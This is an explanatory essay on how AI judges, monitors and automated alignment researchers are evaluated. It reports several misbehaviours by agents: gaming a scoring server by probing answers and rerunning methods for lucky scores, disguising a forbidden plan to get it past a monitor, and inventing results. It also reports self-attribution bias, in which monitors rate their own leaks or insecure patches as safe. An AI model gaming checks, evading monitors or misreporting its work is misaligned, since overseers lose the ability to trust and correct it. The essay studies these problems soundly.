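A test for self-attribution bias must change how the work appears to the judge while keeping the work itself the same. In *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026), Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues asked ten models to rate computer code and actions such as sending an email. In the baseline, the user pasted the work into a new conversation and asked for a rating. In the comparison, the work appeared in the model's own earlier turn, and the user asked for a rating as a follow-up. In a further version, the model produced and rated the work in a single reply.

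In one experiment, GPT-5 wrote patches for real software bugs and rated whether they were correct. The projects' own tests showed which patches worked. Across pairs of one working and one failing patch, GPT-5 rated the working patch higher 99% of the time when it did the rating in a new conversation. This fell to 92% when the patch was in an earlier turn of the same conversation, and to 89% when GPT-5 wrote and rated the patch in one reply. The drop to 89% occurred mostly because GPT-5 gave failing patches higher ratings.

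The effect could be dangerous in security reviews. The researchers planted comments in program files to steer a model towards insecure code, and kept the cases where it followed them. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve an insecure patch when the patch appeared as its own work. In another experiment, an assistant with access to company email leaked confidential documents. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of such a leak 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as something the model had just done.

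Telling the model "you wrote this" had little effect, and average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other whatever the prompt said about authorship. The bias appeared when the conversation implied authorship, and it was usually strongest when the model really had written the work. More reasoning did not reliably reduce the bias. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, it separated good from bad equally well whether or not the conversation implied that it had written them. A developer who tests a monitor on a stock collection of another model's actions may therefore see no bias, and then deploy the monitor where the bias is large.

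This is the easiest of the three problems to fix, because the developer can copy the work into a new conversation. Doing so takes somewhat more computation, since a follow-up question in the existing conversation can reuse what was already computed. Khullar and colleagues used short, simple tasks, and they do not know how strong the effect is in sessions that run for hours.

### Agreement beyond chance

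To find out whether two models make the same mistakes, it is not enough to count how often they agree. Accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right. A common measure therefore subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

$$k=\frac{\text{observed agreement}-\text{expected agreement}}{1-\text{expected agreement}}.$$

Take two models that each answer 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors are unrelated, both are right on $0.8\times0.8=64\%$ of the questions and both are wrong on $0.2\times0.2=4\%$, so they should agree on 68%. Suppose they actually agree on 90%. Then

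$$k=\frac{0.90-0.68}{1-0.68}\approx0.69.$$

A value of 0 means they agree no more than unrelated models would, and 1 means they always agree. Because the two models are equally accurate, $k$ here equals the correlation $r$ in the formula for how often two checks both miss a fault. They disagree on 10% of the questions, so each is wrong alone on 5%, and both are wrong on 15% instead of the 4% expected if their errors were independent.

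*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) changes this measure in two ways. Its version, CAPA, counts two different wrong answers to a multiple-choice question as disagreement, whereas the basic version counts them as agreement. CAPA also uses the probability that each model gives to every option. If one model gives "yes" a 51% chance and another gives it 49%, the basic version records opposite answers, but CAPA records an agreement of about one half because both models are almost evenly split between "yes" and "no".

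Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used a simpler measure, which is how often two models' answers match on the questions both got wrong. Yes-or-no questions have only one wrong answer, so the result would always be 100%, and the measure is useful only for questions with three or more options. It also doesn't show how often both models are wrong.

### How often models share a wrong answer

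Kim and colleagues used stored answers from two public leaderboards. On HELM, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On HuggingFace's leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% at random. Corrected for chance as above, the results are 0.40 for HELM and 0.34 for HuggingFace.

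Some of this agreement has ordinary causes. Question writers include tempting wrong options that would fool people too. And if an official answer is wrong, two good models would both give the true answer, and the leaderboard would count it as a shared error.

Using models from different developers reduced agreement on wrong answers less than one might hope. On HELM, sharing a developer raised this agreement by about 2 percentage points, while it rose by about 13 points when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On HuggingFace, a shared developer raised it by about 7 points, a shared base architecture by about 8, and the same increase in accuracy by about 5. In the most extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public link between the two.

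Goel and colleagues found a similar trend with their own measure, CAPA. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in its group. The more accurate the models were, the more alike their mistakes became, even though CAPA corrects for accuracy. Harder questions explained little of the trend. Errors in the answer key might explain some of it, since accurate models would be the most likely to agree on the true answer and so be marked wrong together.

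Shared errors distort a judge's marks in a predictable way. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for marking the others. The tested model then gets credit whenever it agrees with the judge, including when both give the same wrong answer, and gets none when it is right and the judge is wrong. Hence

$$\text{judged score}-\text{true score}=P(\text{same wrong answer})-P(\text{only the tested model is right}).$$

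In an invented example, a judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. When the judge and the model it is judging are both wrong, they give the same answer 60% of the time.

| Questions out of 100 | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 55 | 75 |
| Only the judge right | 25 | 5 |
| Only the tested model right | 5 | 15 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 9 | 3 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 6 | 2 |
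| True score | 60 | 90 |
| Score from the judge | 64 | 78 |

The judge shrinks a real difference of 30 points to 14. In the leaderboard data, judges likewise gave too much credit to models less accurate than themselves, especially their own relatives, and too little to more accurate ones. A predecessor that grades a more capable successor this way will tend to underrate its progress. The result applies to judges that rely on their own answer to a question. A judge that can follow a proof it could not have found may do better.

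Goel and colleagues tested a more typical arrangement, in which nine judges marked written answers from 39 models without seeing an official answer. Qwen2.5-72B passed 71% of the answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version of the questions, with 51% right against 41%. All nine judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them more, including models from other families. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

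They call this affinity bias, after the tendency of recruiters to favour candidates like themselves. But a judge can produce the pattern without any preference for similar models. If it marks a wrong answer as correct, it will do so whichever model wrote it, and similar models are more likely to give that answer. The study is also correlational, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to its judge without changing its abilities.

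Differences between models can also be useful in training. In another experiment, Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels from smaller ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. The larger model improved more on tasks where the two had made different mistakes, presumably because the smaller model's labels contained information the larger one lacked. This link weakened considerably but remained after the researchers controlled for the gap in accuracy between the two models.

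### When the judge changes between versions

Developers replace their judges as better models appear, which can make scores rise without any improvement in the model under test. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, call such a change in the standard of judgement evaluator drift. Suppose a company publishes a score of 80 for its old model and, a year later, 88 for the new one. In the meantime it has also replaced the judge. It still has the answers of both models, so it asks both judges to mark both sets:

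| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Old judge | 80 | 82 |
| New judge | 86 | 88 |

Under either judge, the new model scores 2 points higher than the old one. The other 6 points of the apparent 8-point gain come from the change of judge. Separating the two effects requires the old judge's score for the new model (82) and the new judge's score for the old model (86), so the company has to keep the old model's answers and access to the old judge.

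The split is not always so clear. If the new judge had given the models 84 and 90, the improvement would be 2 points according to the old judge and 6 according to the new one. The new judge might be favouring the new model, perhaps because they belong to the same generation, or the old judge might be failing to recognise better work. Deciding between these explanations would require a third set of marks, from people or from tests with known answers. Anthropic replaced the models that score its behavioural audit between Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, so comparing those two models' scores would require the same judges for both.

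A judge that never changes can still steer development in the wrong direction. Gong and colleagues give the example of two candidate updates that lead to harmful actions in 10% and 30% of trials. Choosing between them at random would give an average rate of 20%. A judge that always picks the more harmful update, perhaps because that update completes more tasks, raises the rate to 30%. To detect this, a developer must also keep and test the rejected candidates.

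### What each remedy misses

Using a judge from another developer avoids the bias towards a model's own or its family's work, but the judge can still share the tested model's errors. In the studies by Goel's and Kim's teams, more accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. Such models may have learned from the same web pages or from each other's output, as Nvidia's models did from text written by Qwen models. Measuring how often a judge makes the same errors as the tested model on questions with known answers is therefore a better way to choose it than checking who developed it.

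Spiliopoulou and colleagues recommend a panel of judges from several families when no human scores are available. Averaging cancels the peculiarities of single judges but not the errors they share. If each of $n$ judges has an error variance of $\sigma^2$ and any two judges' errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of their average is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n}\right).$$

With $\rho=0.5$, five judges reduce the variance by 40%, and even a thousand could not reduce it by more than half.

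When a computer can verify the answers, no judge is needed. This works for mathematics and much of programming, but there is no such test for honest advice or a sensible research plan. Official answers can also be wrong, and a program can pass its tests and still be insecure. Verifiable tasks can also help in choosing judges, because Chen and colleagues found that models that solved a kind of task well were generally better at judging it. But Qwen2.5-72B, the most accurate model in that study, was also the one that most often favoured its own answers in mathematics when they were wrong, so even a strong judge needs to be tested on how it handles its own mistakes.

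A fixed reference judge keeps scores comparable from year to year. But it also keeps the same blind spots, and it will increasingly underrate models with more knowledge than it has. New models may also fail in ways nobody had thought of when the developer chose the judge. A sensible compromise is to keep the old judge for comparison, add a new one to cover those failures, and have both score the same answers for at least one generation of models.

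A developer can have people score a random sample of answers and use their scores to correct the judge's marks on the rest. Suppose a judge passes 82% of 10,000 answers. In a random sample of 400, it passes 83% and people pass 79%, a gap of 4 points, so the corrected estimate is 78%. If the people and the judge disagree on 10% of the sample, the margin of error is about 3.1 percentage points, compared with 4.0 using the human marks alone. That is still too wide to confirm a 2-point improvement, and people would have to mark almost 3,800 answers to narrow it to 1 point.

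A correction that works for other companies' models may be wrong for models in the judge's own family. Spiliopoulou and colleagues therefore advise sampling the two groups separately, and doing so for each quality being judged, which multiplies the human work. Comparing model judges with people also cannot expose a bias that both share. In the study's data, model judges gave longer answers higher scores, but the link practically disappeared once the researchers accounted for human scores, because people had also rated those answers higher. The longer answers may have been better, or people and models may both overrate long answers.

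## Automated alignment researchers and the people who grade them

Alignment research is the search for ways to make AI models behave as their developers intend. Developers have begun to give some of this work to AI agents, so a model may invent the methods used to train its successor. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on one research problem for five days and far outscored two human researchers.

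The problem was weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model when only a weaker one can supply the answers. The weak model stands in for people, and the strong model for a future AI more capable than they are. In the main task, a model predicted which of two chatbot replies people had preferred. A Qwen model with half a billion parameters labelled the training examples, making many mistakes, and a Qwen model eight times as large learned from those labels. Ideally, the larger model learns the intended task despite the mistakes and does better than the smaller one.

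The researchers measured success as the share of the gap recovered:

$$\text{gap recovered}=\frac{\text{result}-\text{floor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{floor}}.$$

The floor is the weak teacher's own score, and the ceiling is the strong model's score after training on the correct answers. The two people recovered 23% of the gap, which with an illustrative floor of 60 and ceiling of 80 corresponds to a score of $60+0.23\times20=64.6$. The agents recovered 97%, or 79.4. A one-point error in the score changes the share recovered by 5 percentage points if the gap is 20 points, but by 25 if the gap is 4, so the researchers chose two models with a wide gap between their scores.

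The two people spent seven days tuning four published methods. The agents worked for 800 hours in total, which cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour. If the two people worked eight-hour days, they had 112 hours between them, a seventh of the agents' time. The agents also started with the team's code for the published methods and could invent new methods. The experiment shows that $18,000 can buy a much better method for this problem, but not that an hour of an agent's work is worth more than an hour of a person's.

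People chose the problem, the data and the scoring rule. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account for general readers, says the company deliberately picked a problem unusually well suited to automation, because one objective number measures progress on it. The agents proposed ideas, ran the experiments and decided what to try next. A remote server scored their predictions, and people inspected the results and disqualified entries in which the agents had cheated.

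### How the agents gamed the score

The researchers removed the correct answers from the agents' workspace but let the agents submit predictions to the scoring server as often as they liked. Each question had two possible answers, so an agent could find the correct one by changing a single prediction and seeing whether its score rose. The agents did this for the five questions they were least sure about. On a test of 1,000 questions with a floor of 60% and a ceiling of 80%, one corrected answer raises the gap recovered by half a percentage point.

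In a mathematics task, an agent noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually right and told the strong model to choose it. In a coding task, where the model had to predict whether a program was correct, an agent ran the program against some tests. That is good practice in ordinary software work, but here it bypassed the weak teacher, so the high score was not evidence about weak-to-strong supervision.

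Some agents also trained with many random seeds, kept the luckiest model and used it to train the next generation. The researchers had predicted none of these tricks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours. Wen and colleagues concede that unlimited scoring turned their test set into a validation set, which is data used to choose between candidates. Some of the 97% may therefore be luck, even in entries that did not cheat.

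To test on fresh data, the researchers applied two methods from the chat task to mathematics and coding, adjusting only their settings. The best method recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding, where the human baseline was about half that. The other recovered 75% in mathematics but made performance worse in coding. It relied on the strong model's own untrained guesses, which were much less accurate for code.

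The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training systems. It improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical account it had recovered 78% of the gap, so the method that recovered 97% was apparently not tested in production. The tested method estimates which of the weak teacher's labels are wrong, partly from the strong model's own leanings. On the production data, those leanings were too weak to help. The researchers had asked the model to choose between A and B immediately, and they suspect that letting it reason first would have given a stronger signal. One failed attempt is little evidence about the agents' other ideas, but it shows that a high score on small models is not enough to justify changing how a company trains a large one.

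### Vague directions and fixed plans

In the April experiment, researchers helped the agents by giving each one a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as examining the model's internal workings or changing how much weight each training example received. Without these suggestions, the agents soon converged on similar ideas and recovered a little under three times the human figure, well short of 97%.

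The agents did worse when given more detailed guidance. One version of the system prescribed a fixed workflow of proposing ideas, planning, writing code, testing and analysing. This workflow pushed the agent into a full experiment even when the idea rested on an untested assumption, which an agent without a fixed workflow would usually check first with a small test. Starting from a long list of specific ideas that Claude had generated also worked badly. These last two findings come from development runs, and the researchers did not confirm them at full scale.

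### Ten alignment failures and 28 researchers

In August 2026, a second study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), compared agents with many more people than the first did. It used agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training).

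Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They began with a survey of earlier research by other agents. An agent proposed a training method and wrote a short paper on it before seeing any result, so that it could not change its explanation afterwards. A monitor, also based on Opus 4.8, checked the code. The agent then trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate evaluator scored the outcome.

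For each benchmark, the score was again the share of a gap closed, this time between the untrained model's score and a perfect one. The evaluator combined three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean. With three benchmarks and shares $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$, this is

$$\text{score}=(c_1c_2c_3)^{1/3}.$$

Agents had to improve on every benchmark because the score was a geometric mean. A method that closed half the gap on two benchmarks and none on the third would score 0, although its ordinary average would be 33%. The evaluator also rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

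The agents improved the target models on all ten failures. For every failure, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents' methods did better than the untrained model in almost every case on the final test, Petri, an automated behavioural audit similar to the one Anthropic used for Opus 4.6.

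The study compared agents with human researchers on seven of the ten failures. The 28 researchers averaged 2.5 years in AI safety, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They submitted 30 ideas, which the study's team implemented and scored. On all seven failures, the best agent method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

| | Human researchers | Claude agents |
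|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to 8 hours per researcher | Five agents for up to 48 hours per failure |
| Methods scored per failure | About 4 | About 150 |
| Scores seen while working | None | One after every attempt |
| Cost | $150 an hour | About $4 an hour in model fees |

At these rates, five agents running for the full 48 hours cost $960 in model fees, less than the $1,200 for eight hours of one researcher's time, though the agents also need chips for their experiments.

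Chen, Wen and Kirchner do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a result and the best of about 150 noisy scores is partly due to luck. If all the methods were equally good and their scores had the same random error, the best of 150 would still beat the best of four by about 1.6 standard deviations of that error on average. The human researchers also may not have been the strongest in the field.

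The scoring rule made the humans' lack of feedback a particularly serious handicap. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check for lost capabilities. A researcher who could run one trial might have noticed that the method was damaging the model's mathematics and made it gentler. The agents could make such corrections repeatedly. They took 6.4 hours to overtake the best human idea and, at an even pace, would have tried about twenty methods by then, which suggests that their first ideas were often no better than that one. A fairer test would compare those first ideas with the human ones, or give people the same scoring system for the same number of hours.

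The study also tested whether human ideas made good starting points. In 30 runs, the agents had to implement a researcher's idea faithfully before they could change or abandon it. They did about as well in these runs as in 30 others where they chose their own direction. Giving five agents five different human ideas did not help either, although varied starting points had helped a lot in April. The August ideas were much more specific, and the shared survey of earlier research may already have given the agents enough to work with.

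The agents could do without a personal adviser, but they still relied on ideas that people had published. About 98% of their methods for sycophancy built on one published approach. When the researchers removed the literature survey, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, though this was a single run.

### Cheating, and a first trial on a Claude model

A monitoring system flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods in the August study (2.4%) as cheating. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method hoping to score higher by chance, which one agent called "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In other cases, agents imitated a benchmark's format in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the monitor. The study reported none of the flagged methods as its best, and only one, a lucky rerun, reached the top three on its leaderboard.

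The true rate may be higher, because the agents and the reviewer that confirmed the suspected cases were both Opus 4.8 and could share blind spots. The agents' tactics in these cases were not very subtle, but Chen, Wen and Kirchner warn that a more determined agent might tamper with the scoring or report only its best runs.

In a further test on a much more capable model, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 was the slightly weaker model on a general capability index. It tested over 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best one used only about 2,400 examples. The resulting model scored 65% on alignment, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8 after Anthropic's full training.

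That is impressive for so little data, but the comparison favours Sonnet 5, which used Petri to guide its search and was then scored by the same audit. The full training also had to shape far more than the ten behaviours the audit covered.

### When experts grade an open-ended project

The April and August studies gave agents a number to improve. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested what happens without one. They gave agents the central questions of two research papers that were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. Researchers who had written those papers, and had spent months on the same questions, graded the results as if reviewing for a conference.

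Each agent, based on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional money for computing. One research question was how well developers can control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data that no longer resembles what it handled before. The agents searched the literature, fixed faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and they needed human help with only one software bug. The graders found the agents' initial hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

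They nevertheless rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had dropped promising ideas after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. One had planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on an approach after 5. The other tried several ways to detect changed data, failed, and then argued that no detector of this kind could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this "a huge leap". Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.

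Each agent could ask a fresh copy of the model to review its paper, and in about fifteen rounds these reviews never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, although the research needed a new approach. They could also use outside AI reviewers. The most lenient, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts, while the others were far more critical. Both agents gave the lenient verdict too much weight and cited it in their final reports.

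Extra reviewers can make a check weaker if the author decides which one to believe. Suppose three reviewers each have a 20% chance of wrongly accepting a bad paper, independently of one another. The chance that at least one accepts it is

$$1-0.8^3\approx49\%.$$

If all three have to accept, the chance is 0.8%. Shared biases among the reviewers would raise that figure, but the author's freedom to choose causes a problem even when the reviewers are independent.

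The human graders could be wrong too, since they knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own solutions. But the rejections look justified, because the agents' AI reviewers had raised many of the same objections and both papers broke the conference's page limit, which alone would have led to rejection. Because both papers were bad, the study cannot show whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one.

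Kirgis and colleagues studied only two questions, and they disclose that some of the team were known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. They repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and saw similar failures. The team had partly underestimated the agents, since nine of the eleven collaborators who responded expected them to get stuck in engineering errors.

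They found no sign that the agents had faked results to make their papers more attractive. In five cases a subagent invented or misrepresented a result, but the main agent caught every one before the final draft. Without a score to raise, the agents had less to gain from the tricks they used in April. The papers were bad mainly because the agents accepted weak evidence and stopped too soon.

### What a score leaves for people to judge

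Opus 4.8 found successful methods for ten alignment failures but could not produce an acceptable paper on either of two open questions. For the alignment failures, every attempt produced a score that the agent could use to judge its progress. For the open questions, the agent had to decide what counted as progress, whether a failed experiment refuted the idea or was just too small, and when to start again.

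A clear score does not guarantee success, though. Epoch AI tested whether agents could independently discover a training technique as good as a recent human one that they had never seen. The human technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model teach itself from its previous mistakes. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that the agents' best attempts achieved 15% of its performance gains, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Its subtitle, "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise", warns readers not to rely on the agents' own accounts. The comparison is demanding, since Epoch chose a human idea that was already known to work, and most human projects would probably fall short of it too. Still, the agents could measure their progress, and they needed a new idea more than further adjustments.

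According to OpenAI's own records, its agents succeeded without help in 79% of research tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but in only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. Such code is relatively easy to test, so a task can be easy to check and still be hard for an agent to do.

Being able to check an agent's work matters most when its failures would otherwise go unnoticed. When an agent recovers only 15% of a measured gain, people can see that it fell short. But Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that alignment research includes many "fuzzy" tasks, whose results are hard to judge. Even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work, it could contain systematic errors that both people and other agents miss. Developers would then be wrongly confident that the next model was safe.

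Polished writing can make this problem worse. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* reports on an experiment in which 936 agents typically each led a study. In blind comparisons with human papers, the agents' work scored higher for rigour and clarity but lower for novelty and significance. Only 20% of the agents' studies introduced a new method, concept or problem, compared with 89% of the human ones. When reviewers read only the text, they missed flaws that appeared when someone ran the code and data.

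Running the code can confirm that an experiment produced the reported numbers, but someone still has to decide whether those numbers support the conclusion. An outsider who doubts one of the April methods can apply it to a new dataset and see how much of the gap it recovers. Checking the claim that no detector could exist is much harder, because the outsider would have to look for one, which is the research the agent had abandoned.

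## Research decisions in which a model's choice was compared with a person's

When Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on open questions, the agents failed mainly at deciding what to do next. In June 2026 Anthropic published a test of this ability based on decisions its researchers had made at work.

The decisions came from sessions between January and March 2026. In each one, a researcher was working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing or why a model had scored poorly on a benchmark. The test had four steps:

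1. Anthropic found a moment at which the researcher took a detour, meaning a direction that sent the session off course before it recovered.
2. It showed a model only the work up to that moment and asked what the model would do next.
3. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the researcher or the tested model had the better next step.
4. Anthropic repeated this for 129 such moments and for nine Claude models.

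Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time. Mythos Preview, tested in April 2026, beat it 64% of the time. With 129 moments, the margin of error on the second figure is about 8 percentage points either way.

Anthropic also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been strong. In these cases, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. This figure is for the models in general, so Mythos Preview's own result may have been higher or lower.

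### What a win rate of 64% means

Suppose that a share $q$ of all research decisions resemble the detours and the rest resemble the strong moves. If 20% is also right for Mythos Preview, its suggestion would be the better one in this share of all decisions:

$$0.64q+0.20(1-q).$$

This exceeds one half only when $0.44q$ is greater than 0.30, so $q$ must exceed about 68%. The model's choice would usually be better only if the researcher went wrong in more than two thirds of all decisions.

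| Share of decisions that are detours | Share in which the model's step is better |
|---|---|
| 10% | 24% |
| 30% | 33% |
| 50% | 42% |
| 70% | 51% |

The threshold is only approximate. If Mythos Preview won 30% of the strong moments instead of 20%, the threshold would fall to about 59%. Many real decisions also lie between a detour and a strong move. The win rate counts every decision equally, although one wrong turn may waste ten minutes and another a week.

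An equally good model should score above half on the detours, because the researcher's choice at those moments is already known to be poor. Suppose a researcher and a model each pick a good step 70% of the time, independently, and a judge splits ties evenly. When the researcher has picked badly, the model wins 70% of the time and ties the other 30%, for a score of 85%. When the researcher has picked well, the model can only tie or lose, and it scores 35%. Over all decisions, the model scores $0.3\times85\%+0.7\times35\%=50\%$, as expected for two equals.

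Mythos Preview's 64% is well below 85%, and the 20% is below 35%. The comparison is a little harsh, since the moments that mislead researchers are probably harder than average for models too. Still, in 36% of the detours the judge thought Mythos Preview's suggestion was no better than the step that had sent the session off course. Anthropic uses the researchers' choices as a baseline for measuring progress between models, and warns that the test is not a like-for-like comparison of human and model judgement.

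A model can be a useful adviser long before people should follow it every time. If 30% of decisions are detours, the model has the better idea in about a third of all cases. Taking its advice then improves more decisions than it worsens, provided the researcher is at least twice as likely to accept a better suggestion as a worse one. The test did not measure whether researchers can tell better suggestions from worse ones, because they never saw the suggestions.

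### Hindsight and the Claude judge

A sensible decision can look like a mistake once the outcome is known. Suppose that 70 of every 100 crashes of a certain type come from the network and 30 from a memory setting. An engineer who checks the network first is right to do so, but in 30 of 100 sessions the check will look like a mistake. A model that always suggested the memory setting would win all 30 of those comparisons, although its advice is worse.

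The control set protects against this error, because the same model would lose the 70 sessions in which the network was to blame. The 20% is therefore as important as the 64%, though Anthropic gives it only in a footnote.

Knowing the outcome helps the judge when a model's suggestion points towards the cause that the researcher eventually found. It helps much less when the model proposes a different approach, because nobody tried that approach and the judge has to guess what would have happened. The judge may therefore underrate a good plan that differs from the one that happened to work.

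The judge also belonged to the same family as every model it compared with the researchers. The experiments on model judges found that GPT and Claude judges tend to score models from their own family slightly too high. Anthropic ran the control set partly to check for bias in the judge, and the result rules out a judge that nearly always picks Claude, but a smaller bias could remain. If the judge wrongly gave Claude one in ten of the comparisons that the researcher should have won, the true win rates would be about 60% and 11%, and the threshold for $q$ would rise from 68% to 80%.

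The researchers were using Claude during the sessions, so some of their detours may have started with a suggestion from Claude. The test therefore compares a model's choice with that of a person who already had a model's help.

The improvement from 51% to 64% is more convincing than either figure alone, because both models were tested on the same moments and hindsight affected the marking of both. The improvement could still partly reflect a judge that has more in common with newer models. A stronger test would restart each session from the same point, carry out both proposed steps, and let people compare the results without knowing which step the model had proposed. Such a test should often be possible, though expensive, because much of this work runs on computers that can return to an earlier state.

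### The settings that Andrej Karpathy missed

Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, told the podcast No Priors in March 2026 that an agent had improved his code for training a small GPT-2-type language model. He had two decades of experience and thought the code was in good shape after tuning it by hand. The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research* reports that the tuning had taken him months. He left the agent running overnight, and it found settings he had missed.

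Karpathy had forgotten to apply weight decay to one group of weights, the value embeddings. Weight decay gently pulls a network's weights towards zero, which stops them from growing too large. Karpathy also hadn't tuned the Adam betas enough. These are two numbers that control how much the training procedure takes earlier steps into account. Because these settings affect one another, changing one can require adjusting others, and a person who tunes them one at a time can easily miss a good combination.

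The best-known figures come from a longer run. Kahn reports in *‘The Karpathy Loop’* (2026) that the agent conducted 700 experiments over two days and found 20 improvements. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a larger model, which trained 11% faster. According to *The Dawn of Autonomous ML*, the time needed to reach GPT-2's quality fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

According to an article for the technology publisher O'Reilly, the agent edits a single file, trains the model for five minutes and measures its prediction error. It keeps the change if the result beats the best so far and otherwise goes back to the previous version. The measurement and the selection rule are fixed. Karpathy set the goal and the limits beforehand and decided what to do with the results.

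It is much easier to tell who was right here than in Anthropic's test, because anyone can run both versions of the code and time them. A rule that keeps every measured improvement will also keep some lucky results, perhaps including a lucky random seed. But the gain on a larger model is good evidence that many of the 20 changes really helped.

The case is better evidence of the agent's thoroughness than of its judgement. About 97% of its experiments led to no improvement, and few people would run 700 experiments on code they already considered well tuned. The missing weight decay was also an oversight, so the agent was not overruling a considered decision by Karpathy.

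Some critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered AutoML, the older practice of tuning models automatically. According to Kahn, he replied that the older architecture searches were far weaker, because his agent could write any code and learn from earlier experiments. That is a real difference, but older tuning methods can also adjust the kind of settings he mentioned in the interview. Comparing the agent with such a method, using the same computing time, would show how much the language model had added.

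The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as quickly as possible on eight chips, offers some evidence beyond Karpathy's own experiment. METR (2026) reviewed all 77 records set between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43. Four of the records credit an AI agent alongside a person. One of these agents, Station, found that the compiled code had been ignoring the window_size setting, a bug that people had missed for months.

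METR rated none of the four contributions as deep, but they looked much like a random sample of recent contributions by people. Relatively simple changes had produced most of the contest's total speed-up, so finding such changes is valuable. METR warns that the records show only the successes. Nobody outside the teams knows how many attempts failed, how much computing power the agents used or how closely people directed them.

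People also notice problems that agents miss. The O'Reilly article describes a similar agent that its writer left running overnight. The agent completed 40 experiments and reduced the prediction error by 5.9%, but it lost four hours to a bug that an automatic code-checking tool had introduced, and never reported it. The writer found the bug by reading the logs after the results had stopped improving.

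Karpathy limits his claim to tasks that have an objective measure that is easy to compute. He told the No Priors podcast that writing a faster kernel that gives the same output is a perfect fit for agents, but that an agent cannot improve what nobody can evaluate. He finds that models do worse at anything "softer", such as understanding what a person had in mind or knowing when to ask a question. As an example, he says that models that can work on code for hours still tell the same joke about atoms that they told years ago.

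Within that limit, he would remove researchers from most of the process. They could add ideas to a shared queue, but agents would run the experiments and collect whatever worked. People might then sometimes review the collection and either merge changes into the main version of the code or reject them.

### The missing record of overrides

Neither case records a person rejecting a model's advice. In Anthropic's test, the models made their suggestions after the sessions had ended, and Karpathy adopted what his agent found. Judging an override requires a case in which a person knowingly chose a different course from the one a model recommended, and later evidence showed which was better. No published case from AI development in 2025 or 2026 appears to qualify.

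Several cases come close to a person overruling a model's research choice. The Darwin Gödel Machine paper reports that researchers rejected the top score of an agent that had removed the evidence of its failures, and Anthropic's staff disqualified agents that had cheated. Both groups threw out a corrupted result, which is easier to justify than turning down a plausible proposal about what to try next. The study of human ratings of training data compared automatic filters, and nobody in it overruled one.

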